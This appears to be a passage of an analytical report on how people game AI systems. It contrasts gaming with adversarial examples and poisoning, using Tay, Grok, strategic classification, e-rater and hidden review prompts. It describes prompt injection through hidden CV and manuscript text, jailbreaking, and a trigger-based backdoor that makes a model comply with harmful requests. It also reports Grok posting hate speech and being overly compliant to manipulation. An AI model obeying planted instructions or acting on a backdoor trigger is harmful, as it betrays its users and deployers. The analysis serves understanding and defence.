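A person can sometimes exploit a model without altering anything. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes failures that can arise when several people, companies or programs act on the same system, even if none of them is malicious. In the failure Manheim calls adversarial optimisation, an opponent understands the victim's model well enough to find cases where it performs badly or where its choices serve the opponent.

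In one of Manheim's simple mathematical models, the victim wants cases with a high true value but can see only a measurement, which equals the true value plus random error. The opponent knows which cases have larger errors. For example, a broker might earn a fee on every loan a bank approves. All the applicants in one group have a true quality of 50, but their scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 30, so about one in six will score 80 or more by luck. If the broker submits only those applicants, the bank sees scores of 80 or more and lends to people whose quality is 50. If the standard deviation were 5, almost nobody would reach 80 and the trick would fail.

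The broker has not altered an input or corrupted the training data, and the bank's model gives the same scores it normally would. This is gaming by selection, and a definition of adversarial examples that requires an altered input would not cover it. Manheim gives a similar example from electricity markets that set prices with a known optimisation formula. A company that owns power plants can time their maintenance to get prices that favour it, even if the formula is working correctly. Manheim says the American energy company Enron did this legally.

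Manheim treats false evidence separately, as input spoofing. The opponent fabricates events that enter the data the victim learns from, such as false product reviews. This is data poisoning, even if the reviews come through the same form honest customers use. He pairs it with input filtering, in which the opponent hides true evidence, for instance by discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews. Filtering is hard to detect by checking records one at a time, because every remaining review may be genuine.

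Financial trading shows how close these methods can be. A trader may try to set off a rush of buying to profit from the price change. Manheim classes this as adversarial optimisation if the trader makes real trades, and as spoofing, which is illegal, if the trader places orders and quickly cancels them. The home buyers who make real purchases and the applicant who invents an income differ in a similar way. However, Manheim's categories do not separate gaming from adversarial examples, because he also classes attackers who copy a model, and can then use what they learn to evade it, under adversarial optimisation.

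### Cases on the boundary

Some acts fit more than one column of the table because an adversarial example is a kind of input, data poisoning is a way of changing a model, and gaming is a way of using knowledge about a system. Gaming may involve either of the other two.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its deployer's. Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort applications, and an applicant adds a line in white type to her CV telling the model to recommend her. She is gaming the system, because the employer invited her to submit a CV and she is exploiting what she knows about how such models respond. The working definition also covers a stranger who puts an instruction on a web page for other people's AI assistants to read, since the assistants take input from web pages. But the stranger is not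 a user or a decision subject, and the harm may fall on the assistant's user, so security staff would have good reason to treat the stranger as an attacker.

In these cases, a model that learned to follow any instruction it reads is behaving as trained, but a model trained to ignore instructions in documents has made a mistake by following them.

The word "poisoning" can be confusing here because it is sometimes applied to more than training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists retrieval, in which a model looks up documents to answer a question, as a target of poisoning alongside several stages of training. An attacker who plants a document in a collection that the model only consults has not changed what the model has learned. If the document contains instructions, the attack is closer to prompt injection.

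Jailbreaking means getting a language model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Kim and colleagues note that safety training does not eliminate models' vulnerability to jailbreaking. As with an adversarial example, the output is an error by the standard of the model's training examples. But the person jailbreaking the model is usually an ordinary user typing into the normal input box, and the working definition counts jailbreaking as gaming.

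Poisoning can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples in which harmful requests received harmful answers if the request ended with a trigger. The model then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them when it was absent. The researchers had trained this weakness into the model, whereas a jailbreaker looks for one that training has left behind.

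Road signs are a standard example in security research. Leslie mentions an altered stop sign that a model mistakes for a speed limit sign. If someone alters the sign with stickers, it still means "stop" to people and the model is wrong, so it is an adversarial example. It also meets the working definition of gaming, because a self-driving car's camera takes in whatever is on the street. Few people would call it gaming in ordinary speech, probably because the person who alters the sign neither uses the car's software nor is judged by it.

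Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and they expect it to be more reliable than putting subtle stickers on the sign. It isn't gaming, because it would also work on human drivers and so doesn't depend on the AI's learned behaviour.

Gaming is hardest to distinguish from data poisoning when a deployer retrains its model on what users do. A seller's false review may raise a product's average rating, which a shop's recommendation model uses as an input. The shop may also train a later model on the review. The first effect is gaming, and the second is poisoning if the seller intended it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is similarly hard to classify because accounts differ on whether its users exploited what it could already do or taught it something new. A useful test is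 whether the trick would still work without further training.

Poisoning also depends on intent. Suppose a pupil submits a string of keywords to get a mark from an automated marker, and the school later uses her answer as training data. Her answer makes the data worse, but this is gaming rather than poisoning because she did not set out to change the model.

### What a separate category would add

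Security specialists could reasonably object that they don't need another category. NIST's categories already cover much gaming, and false reviews can be classed as poisoning. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put adversarial attacks under misuse, where the AI system "may function exactly as designed" and the risk comes from human intent. That description fits the home buyers' credit score well. If gaming were a separate category, two teams might study the same weakness, or each might leave it to the other.

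However, the existing headings do not fit every case. Grey and Segerie define misuse as the intentional deployment of AI to cause harm, but the pupil did not deploy the marker and may intend no harm. Evasion usually implies that the model has made an error, but the model made no error about the broker's applicants. Leslie's guide already separates gaming from the two attacks. It mentions gaming under transparency, as a reason to withhold details that could help bad actors exploit a public service.

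Treating gaming as a separate category would mainly help defenders by changing where they look. The home buyers' credit files are accurate, so the lender would have to compare scores with later outcomes, for instance by checking whether borrowers who had recently opened several cards repaid as often as the model predicted. Similarly, a school could give pupils with high marks a short oral test.

Defenders would also test their systems differently. Searching for the most damaging small change to an input shows what a skilled attacker could do, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a class of twelve-year-olds will try. A school might learn more by asking some pupils to get the highest marks they can without reading the chapter.

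Checks for gaming would also need different timing from checks for data poisoning. Someone who poisons data has to act before the model learns from it, which gives developers a chance to inspect the data, as Kim and colleagues and Souly and colleagues both point out. People who game a system usually start once it is in use and can change their methods when the deployer responds, so a deployer that checks for gaming only before launch will miss most of it.

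If a pupil adds keywords only because the marker underrates her, her answer is evidence that the marker is measuring the wrong thing. Trying to keep her out, as a security team normally does with attackers, is the wrong response. A school that recorded her answer only as an attack might block it and leave the marker unchanged.

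## Was Microsoft's Tay chatbot gamed?

The IEEE's 2017 draft called Microsoft's chatbot Tay "famously gamed", while security specialists cite it as a standard example of data poisoning. The right label depends on how Tay came to post what it did, and Microsoft's public account leaves much of that unexplained.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case, the company designed the bot to copy the speech of a stereotypical female millennial. Microsoft had already released a similar bot in China, Xiaoice, which had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. Tay was meant to entertain young Americans. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reported that Microsoft also built it to study "conversational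 training", and quoted a promise from its website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

Tay began with harmless banter and lame jokes, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, but within a few hours it was posting tweets that praised Hitler and wished feminists dead. Users had found that Tay would post whatever they dictated if they told it to "repeat after me". Microsoft deleted some of the tweets and suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, far too fast for staff to have read each tweet before it appeared.

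On 24 March, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and attributed them to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had built filters and stress-tested Tay with a small group of users. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a critical oversight with this attack. The Next Web (2016) noted that he did not say what the vulnerability was.

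Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent". The company accidentally put it back online during testing on 30 March. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until Microsoft took it offline again.

### What Tay repeated and what it composed

The dictated tweets are weak evidence of what Tay had learned, because users supplied the words. Outsiders don't know whether a programmer wrote the "repeat after me" command or Tay had learned to obey such requests from its training data. Either way, the first user to try it could have got an offensive tweet in Tay's first minute online.

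Other tweets did not repeat the user's words. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". The answer may have come from text Microsoft used to train the bot before the launch, or from something another user had tweeted that day. It could also have been a general-purpose reply, which a bot with no grasp of history might give to any question about whether something happened.

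eWeek describes Tay as parroting users first and later generating offensive conversation of its own. A bot that learned from what it repeated would behave this way. But the same order could appear if Tay learned nothing at all, because news of its behaviour would have drawn more hostile users, with more provocative questions, as the day went on.

Microsoft intended Tay to learn from users. According to the AI Incident Database, the plan was for the bot to discover patterns of language in its conversations and use them in later ones. The website's promise could mean that Microsoft regularly retrained the model on new conversations, that Tay stored users' phrases and reused them, or that it remembered details about each user. Microsoft also wrote on the website that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", which fits the last possibility well. Only retraining or a shared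 store of phrases would let one user's abuse reach another user's conversation. In its explanation, Microsoft did not say which method Tay used, or how often it retrained the model, if at all.

At least some of Tay's behaviour was probably not learned. It gave safe, canned answers about certain sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, a man killed by New York police in 2014. The sentence it repeated on 30 March also reads like a stock message for users who tweet too quickly.

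### Testing three readings

The dictated tweets fit the working definition of gaming. Users knew how Tay would respond and, for amusement or to embarrass Microsoft, used the channel the company had opened to them to get tweets it did not want. If a programmer wrote the command, though, users were exploiting a written rule rather than learned behaviour, as pupils may have done with Edgenuity's marker. The tweets Tay composed are harder to classify. A user who noticed that questions about Hitler produced outrageous answers, and asked more of them for that reason, was gaming the bot, but someone who asked about the Holocaust out of curiosity was not, even if the answer was just as offensive.

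MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, prefers the second reading. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case as "Tay Poisoning" and describes four steps:

- The attackers reached Tay through ordinary Twitter messages.
- They exploited a feedback loop, because Tay used its conversations as training data.
- They skewed that data towards racist and offensive language with the "repeat after me" command.
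- Tay learned the language and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users.

This would explain the tweets Tay composed, and others have accepted it. A memorandum from INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, still lists Tay first among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

The evidence for the last two steps is thin. MITRE cites Microsoft's post, a magazine article and two incident databases, but no training logs or code. Its account has also changed. An earlier version of the entry, copied on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, attributes the attack to "average users" of Twitter and does not mention the repeat command. The current entry attributes it to users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and says they used the command to carry it out. The entry does not explain what evidence prompted either change.

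Tay also fits poorly under *Poison Training Data*, the technique MITRE assigns it to. MITRE describes adversaries who modify a dataset or its labels to embed a hard-to-detect weakness that a trigger later activates. Tay's users needed no trigger, and anyone on Twitter could see the results. A broader definition of poisoning that didn't require a hidden weakness or a trigger would cover the case if users' tweets actually changed what Tay learned.

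Weeks and Cheruvu (2023) studied this kind of attack on chatbots that developers keep training after release. A malicious user feeds toxic conversation to the bot, the developer trains the bot on that conversation, and the updated bot then gives toxic replies to people who have only said hello. In Tay's case, the public record clearly supports only the first step. It doesn't show that Microsoft trained the bot on the abuse within those 16 hours, or that such training caused the replies other users received.

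The third reading is that a feature worked as designed, and its designers had not planned for hostile users. The claim about planning is too strong, since Microsoft had filters, stress tests and canned answers. The company seems to have planned for sensitive subjects but left users a way to dictate the bot's tweets. This reading is compatible with gaming, because "gaming" describes how users exploited what the company had overlooked.

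Microsoft could settle most of the remaining questions from its own records:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What the answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Did a programmer write the repeat command? | Tay's code | If so, the feature worked as built and users gamed a rule. If not, they gamed learned behaviour. |
| Did users' tweets change Tay's later replies? | Training logs, or the same questions put to copies of Tay saved at the start and end of the 16 hours | If not, nobody successfully poisoned it. |
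| Did people who had not provoked Tay get offensive replies, and more of them as the day went on? | All of Tay's conversations, in order | If so, learning becomes a likelier explanation, though the saved copies would be better evidence. |
| Did the users want to change Tay, or only to get a shocking tweet? | Their messages to one another | Poisoning requires the first aim; gaming is possible with either. |

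On present evidence, "gamed" is accurate for the dictated tweets. Poisoning is a plausible explanation for some of the rest, but MITRE states it with more confidence than its sources justify.

### Grok in July 2025

Nine years later, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the same social network, now called X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts came without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). X stopped the bot's text replies that evening.

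Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). He also replied "Exactly" to a claim that users had prompted the hate speech (Mediaite, *Elon Musk Says Grok's Hate Speech Came From It Being 'Too Eager'*). Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* described this as an attempt to blame rogue users. That is a fair reading of "manipulated", but excessive compliance is a fault in the bot, and Musk said xAI was addressing it.

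xAI's own explanation, late on 11 July, concerned its instructions to Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones cause a problem, and identified three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging, like a human's. xAI found that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

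Grok's case differs from the poisoning account of Tay because xAI did not claim Grok had learned from users that day. The instructions were in the system prompt, the text a deployer gives a language model before it reads a user's message. Changing that text can alter every reply without training. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a post quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

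Some users may still have gamed Grok by noticing that it matched the tone of a thread and writing something extreme to get an extreme answer. But a person who asked an ordinary question below somebody else's extremist posts could have got much the same reply without trying. xAI did not say how many of the offensive replies arose in each way.

Musk offered a different explanation on 12 July. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as writing that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI had just ruled out the foundation model, the underlying language model, as the cause. Both explanations may be partly right. None of the three lines mentions Hitler, so that material must have come from what the model had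 learned or from the text it was reading. But the old instructions explain why the trouble began when it did, and xAI tested them directly, although the company's own statement is the only evidence for the result.

A few days later, xAI described a related fault in its new model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) reported that users could get a bad answer just by asking the model for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

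### Blaming users for design choices

Grok provides a before-and-after comparison. X had plenty of hostile users on 6 July, and they had not all become more hostile by 8 July, but xAI had changed its instructions to the bot. An explanation that mentions only manipulation leaves out this change, which the company controlled.

Xiaoice, a bot similar to Tay but with different users, reportedly caused no major incident, so Twitter's users look like the main difference. The comparison is rough because the two bots may have differed in ways Microsoft did not describe. Even if the users did make the difference, Microsoft chose to release Tay to them and to let a new bot post in public about 100 times a minute. It also either built the repeat command or, if Tay had learned to repeat, failed to find and block that behaviour in testing.

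The people who dictated Nazi slogans to Tay are still responsible for doing so, despite the deployer's mistake. The episode can therefore be called an attack, though that description directs attention to finding the attackers. Neither company could make the users of a social network polite, but Microsoft could have disabled the repeat command or opened Tay to the public more gradually, and xAI did remove the old instructions.

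Companies will probably keep blaming manipulation when their chatbots misbehave. When Grok later produced absurd praise of Musk, he blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. A deployer can test such a claim by putting ordinary questions to the version of the bot that misbehaved and to the version before it. If the version that misbehaved also gives bad answers to ordinary questions, manipulation can't be the whole explanation. xAI ran roughly this kind of test with its ablations in July 2025, but Lee's post about Tay described no comparable test.

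## How do people game systems that score or sort them?

A person who needs a loan, a good mark or a job has a direct reason to learn what a scoring system rewards. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification, and treat it as a game between a deployer who chooses a rule and a decision subject who responds to it.

### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces its model with an example about school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with books they never read.

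The game has two steps. First, the deployer publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to the people it accepts and 0 to everyone else. Then a person with features x, who knows the rule, decides whether to change them. Changing x into x' has a cost, c(x, x'), which could be money, time or the risk of getting caught. She chooses the x' that makes this as large as possible:

f(x') − c(x, x')

People the rule already accepts have no reason to change anything. Everyone else looks for the easiest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if being accepted is worth more to them than the effort.

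The deployer expects this response and looks for the rule that will produce the greatest number of correct decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues count a decision as correct if it fits the person's original features, so the books in the attic don't make a child better qualified. They define gaming as methods that bring an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules", which is closer to Hill's account than to the working definition. But their formula also covers lying, since a lie is another change with a cost.

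The formula resembles the search for an adversarial example, because in both cases someone looks for a change to the input that will change the output. But someone attacking an image classifier wants it to make an error, while an applicant wants to be accepted, whether or not accepting her is a mistake. She can also make a very large change if it takes little enough effort or money. Early research on spam filters used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues consider that a poor fit for admissions, because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student.

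### A worked example

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and each faked point reduces that benefit by 0.02. An applicant can fake up to 50 points without ending up worse off, because 50 × 0.02 = 1. If applicants who would only break even also fake their scores, everyone with a true score of 550 or more gets a loan.

If 600 was the right cutoff for honest scores, the lender now lends to people with true scores between 550 and 600 whom it would want to refuse. It could raise the cutoff to 650. Applicants can still fake only 50 points, so those with true scores below 600 would no longer get loans.

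| True score | Bar at 600 | Bar at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | Refused; faking 60 points would cost 1.2 | Refused |
| 560 | Approved after spending 0.8 | Refused; faking 90 points would cost 1.8 |
| 620 | Approved at no cost | Approved after spending 0.6 |
| 660 | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

The lender's decisions are now as accurate as if nobody had gamed the score, but an honest applicant at 620 has to spend 0.6 to fake 30 points, or the lender will turn her down. Previously she would have got the loan without spending anything. The lender's defence against gaming has put every qualified applicant between 600 and 650 in the same position of having to game the score to be approved.

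### What a higher bar costs

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measured this side effect in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define a rule's social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to incur it. If the lender had three qualified applicants with true scores of 610, 640 and 700, the burden would be zero with the bar at 600. With the bar at 650, they would need to spend 0.8, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.33.

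They proved that a deployer facing strategic applicants can't make its decisions more accurate than the original bar does without also increasing the social burden. The proof has three steps:

- Under their assumptions about costs, any rule has the same effect as a bar on people's likelihood of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan.
- Lowering the bar never makes the decisions more accurate, because it lets in more people who are unlikely to repay. Any gain therefore has to come from raising it.
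- A higher bar is never cheaper to reach, and some qualified people will find it more expensive.

A deployer can still choose how strict to be. With the bar at 625, the lender would approve everyone from 575 up, and the applicant at 620 would spend only 0.1. Milli and colleagues argue that such a compromise will often be better than either extreme. Their example is an aid agency that uses a model to decide who gets help after a disaster. The people most in need may be the least able to change their features, so a very strict rule would hurt them, but a lax one would waste scarce aid on false claims.

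The proof assumes that features predicting a better outcome are harder for a person to acquire. This is plausible for loans, since repaying debts is harder than going bankrupt. It may not hold for tricks. For example, a pupil may find it easier to paste in keywords that earn full marks than to write an honest answer that earns half.

Milli and colleagues also applied their theory to 301,536 American credit scores. As the theory requires, borrowers with higher scores were more likely to repay. But the researchers calculated what borrowers would do by assuming that each extra point takes a fixed amount of effort or money, so the study can't show how many people gamed their scores or how much effort or money they used. They do cite evidence that even creditworthy people open credit lines to raise their scores, as Bambauer and Zarsky's home buyers did.

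With a single score, the lender can easily find the best cutoff. When people can change many features, some more easily than others, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) considered a more modest goal, finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. It showed that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method can always do this quickly either. Both results concern the hardest cases, so a particular lender's problem may be much easier.

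### When a rule rewards effort

In the lender's example, every change an applicant makes is fake. If a school applied the same model to an exam, it would count studying for a better mark as gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) separates gaming from real improvement by asking how people divide their effort among several activities, some of which the deployer wants to encourage.

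In their main example, a teacher bases a grade on a test and homework. A pupil has a fixed number of hours to divide between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers from the internet, and the teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but the pupil would need 40 minutes of each, 80 minutes in total, to match the effect of an hour of studying on both marks.

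The teacher still has to choose the weights carefully. If each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating adds 2.7 points, so the pupil will cheat. With these numbers, studying adds the most points as long as each mark counts for less than two-thirds of the grade.

Sometimes no weighting would work. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the pupil could match it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise her marks further. In general, the teacher can find weights that lead the pupil to spend all her time studying if

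(points per hour from studying ÷ points per hour from cheating, on the test) + (points per hour from studying ÷ points per hour from copying, on the homework) ≥ 1

In the original example the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3. In the altered one it is 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3, and the pupil won't study at all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if a scoring rule that never penalises a higher mark can get people to make a particular effort, then some weighted sum of the marks can too. A teacher who can't find suitable weights would therefore gain nothing from a more complicated formula based on the same marks. She would have to make cheating slower, or add a mark that studying raises and cheating does not.

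Restaurants that want to rank higher on a review site face a similar choice. An owner can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at the restaurant, but better food would improve both the reviews and the number of visitors. A site that used both measures would give the owner more reason to improve the food. A marker that only looks for keywords gives a pupil no such extra reason to study, because studying and collecting keywords both raise the same mark, and the pupil will choose whichever is quicker.

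People may also respond to a score in ways that hurt them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's work on a tool that assesses the risk to children in a family. The tool takes into account whether the family has used public services such as food stamps, so parents who know this may avoid help they need in order to look less risky.

### Why the difference is a causal question

The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example already knows that studying leads to learning and copying does not. Deployers often don't know which behaviours lead to the outcome they want. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* describes a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find this out may start contributing more.

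Whether applicants who make extra contributions to software projects are gaming the score depends on whether contributing makes them better engineers. Skilled engineers may contribute because they like to, while learning little from it. In that case, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skills. If contributing does teach people to write better software, the same conduct counts as improvement.

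The company's training data could look the same in both cases, because past contributors would be better engineers on average either way, and a model could predict skill equally well. To tell the cases apart, the company would need to know what happens when people change how much they contribute. It could pay a randomly chosen group of junior engineers to contribute for six months, then compare their skills with those of the rest.

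The paper proves that a deployer can't avoid this problem by finding a cleverer way to design rules, because any method that reliably found rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causes. Roughly, a researcher could suppose that people can change only one feature, then use the method to look for a rule that would lead them to improve. It would find one only if changing that feature affected the quality the deployer cares about. The paper also proves that constructing the costs that Milli and colleagues assume requires causal knowledge.

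Common sense can be wrong about what an incentive will do. The paper cites evidence that rewarding workers for punctuality may not raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it should. Similarly, lenders can't use credit files from before people knew the trick to tell whether home buyers who open credit cards to raise their scores also become more likely to repay.

### Working out what a marker rewards

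Most people have to work out the rule or learn it from others, though the basic model assumes they know it exactly. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) builds on Kleinberg and Raghavan's work by allowing for people who don't fully know the rule or how their features affect one another.

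Uncertainty about a cutoff can make people fake more. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant whose true score is 580, and she thinks the lender's cutoff is equally likely to be 600 or 620. Faking 20 points would cost 0.4 and give her an even chance of approval, for an expected gain of 0.1. Faking 40 points would cost 0.8 but make approval certain, for a gain of 0.2. So she fakes 40 points, twice as many as she would if she knew the cutoff was 600.

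Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* describes how pupils gamed Edgenuity's marker. The platform showed the correct answers at the end of an assignment, which led Dana Simmons to suspect that the marker was checking for keywords. When a question asked how Constantinople's location had helped the Byzantine Empire, her son added words such as "caravan", "ship" and "India". He said he wanted to game the marker because it was an easy way to get a good grade.

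Other pupils were more selective. One said they used keywords when they were "completely clueless", The Independent reported, and another left them out of some answers to avoid attention. Both choices fit the model, because a pupil who can answer the question has little to gain from the trick, and one who uses it in every answer is more likely to get caught. Teachers could review the marks, but pupils doubted that they did, so the risk may have been small. Privacy International noted that short answers made up only a small part of the work, which limited the trick's effect. A few pupils' accounts can't show how common the trick was.

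### Nonsense essays

Edgenuity's marker probably followed a written rule, but e-rater, an essay marker from the American testing company ETS, learned part of its behaviour from examples. Its designers chose the proxies, such as essay length and the number of rare or long words, then used a large collection of essays that people had marked to set the weight of each proxy.

Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that a meaningless essay could do well on these proxies. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that he and three undergraduates built in 2014 after four weekly meetings. It turned one to three words from the user into an essay of about 500 words, full of sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." All four marking systems the group could access gave the essays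 high scores.

Perelman tested e-rater on a paid practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American entrance test for postgraduate study. The site accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, so he mixed paragraphs from two generated essays to make longer ones. He submitted 38 essays, and 16 received the top score of 6. Fourteen of those were 950 to 999 words long. None of the 38 scored below 4.

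The experiment shows that e-rater could give high marks to nonsense, but not that test-takers could easily write such essays themselves. A computer generated the essays, and Perelman submitted them to a practice site rather than in a real exam. An ETS study from the same year found only modest score gains when researchers replaced words with longer, rarer ones, though they changed just 5% of the words in each essay.

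ETS later built a detector for these essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) reported that it could flag them without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They added that the generator was "just one type of gaming strategy". Perelman replied that no one could run the generator in an exam room. He was more worried that students would memorise rare words and learn to pad their sentences, which the detector would probably miss. He also noted that the updated e-rater still gave most of the nonsense essays in ETS's own data between 3 and 5 out of 6, so the flag would matter only if someone acted on it.

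ETS researchers had found a possible sign of coaching in real exams. On average, e-rater scored GRE essays by test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. The researchers suggested that this might be because coaching schools taught students to memorise long passages. A human rater might recognise such a passage as slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. This would be gaming an AI system if the schools chose passages to score well with e-rater, but they may also have been trying to impress human raters.

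Adding proxies encourages real effort only if people can't fake them all with the same trick. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, cheating on the test didn't raise the homework mark. But in essay marking, a student who memorises one long passage full of rare words can improve e-rater's measures of both length and vocabulary.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

A language model can read an essay for its meaning, but it may also follow instructions in the text. Some peer reviewers, the researchers who judge papers before conferences and journals publish them, paste papers into a chatbot to save time. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden messages in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable report. The technique is called prompt injection, and the text is practically invisible to people. Nikkei found 17 such papers from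 14 universities in eight countries, according to *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (Price, 2025).

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts on one large preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before review. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

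The same searches on four other preprint servers found nothing. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could hide a message in the version they send to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

Laboratory evidence suggests hidden messages can influence AI-written reviews. Lin cites research in which hidden text almost entirely controlled the reviews and raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, the messages had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments. Lin does not report that any of the 18 papers received a better review because of its message.

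Adding a message takes an author almost no effort, so the formula for strategic classification implies that many authors would try it. Few papers with such messages have been found, perhaps because authors feared for their reputations, thought it was wrong, had never heard of it or hid the message better than those who were caught. The possible benefit also depends on whether the reviewer uses AI. According to a study Lin cites, AI may have substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release.

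Some authors said they were setting a trap for lazy reviewers. A professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI, according to The Decoder (2025). Lin rejects the defence because a real trap would not need to help the author. The author could, for instance, tell the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without earning praise.

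The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reached a similar view. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it called hidden requests for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compared the requests to bribes, arguing that a reviewer should not accept a bribe but an author who offers one is also at fault. ICML did allow hidden messages meant to detect AI use. Lin prefers the milder label "questionable research practice" for the requests, partly because it doesn't require proof of what the author intended.

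### Conferences set their own traps

ICML used such messages itself in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred to use a model had to work under the ban.

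The organisers then added a hidden instruction to every submitted paper for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. Fifty-one reviewers had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

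These numbers are also a minimum, because reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the paper to a model and copied the answer.

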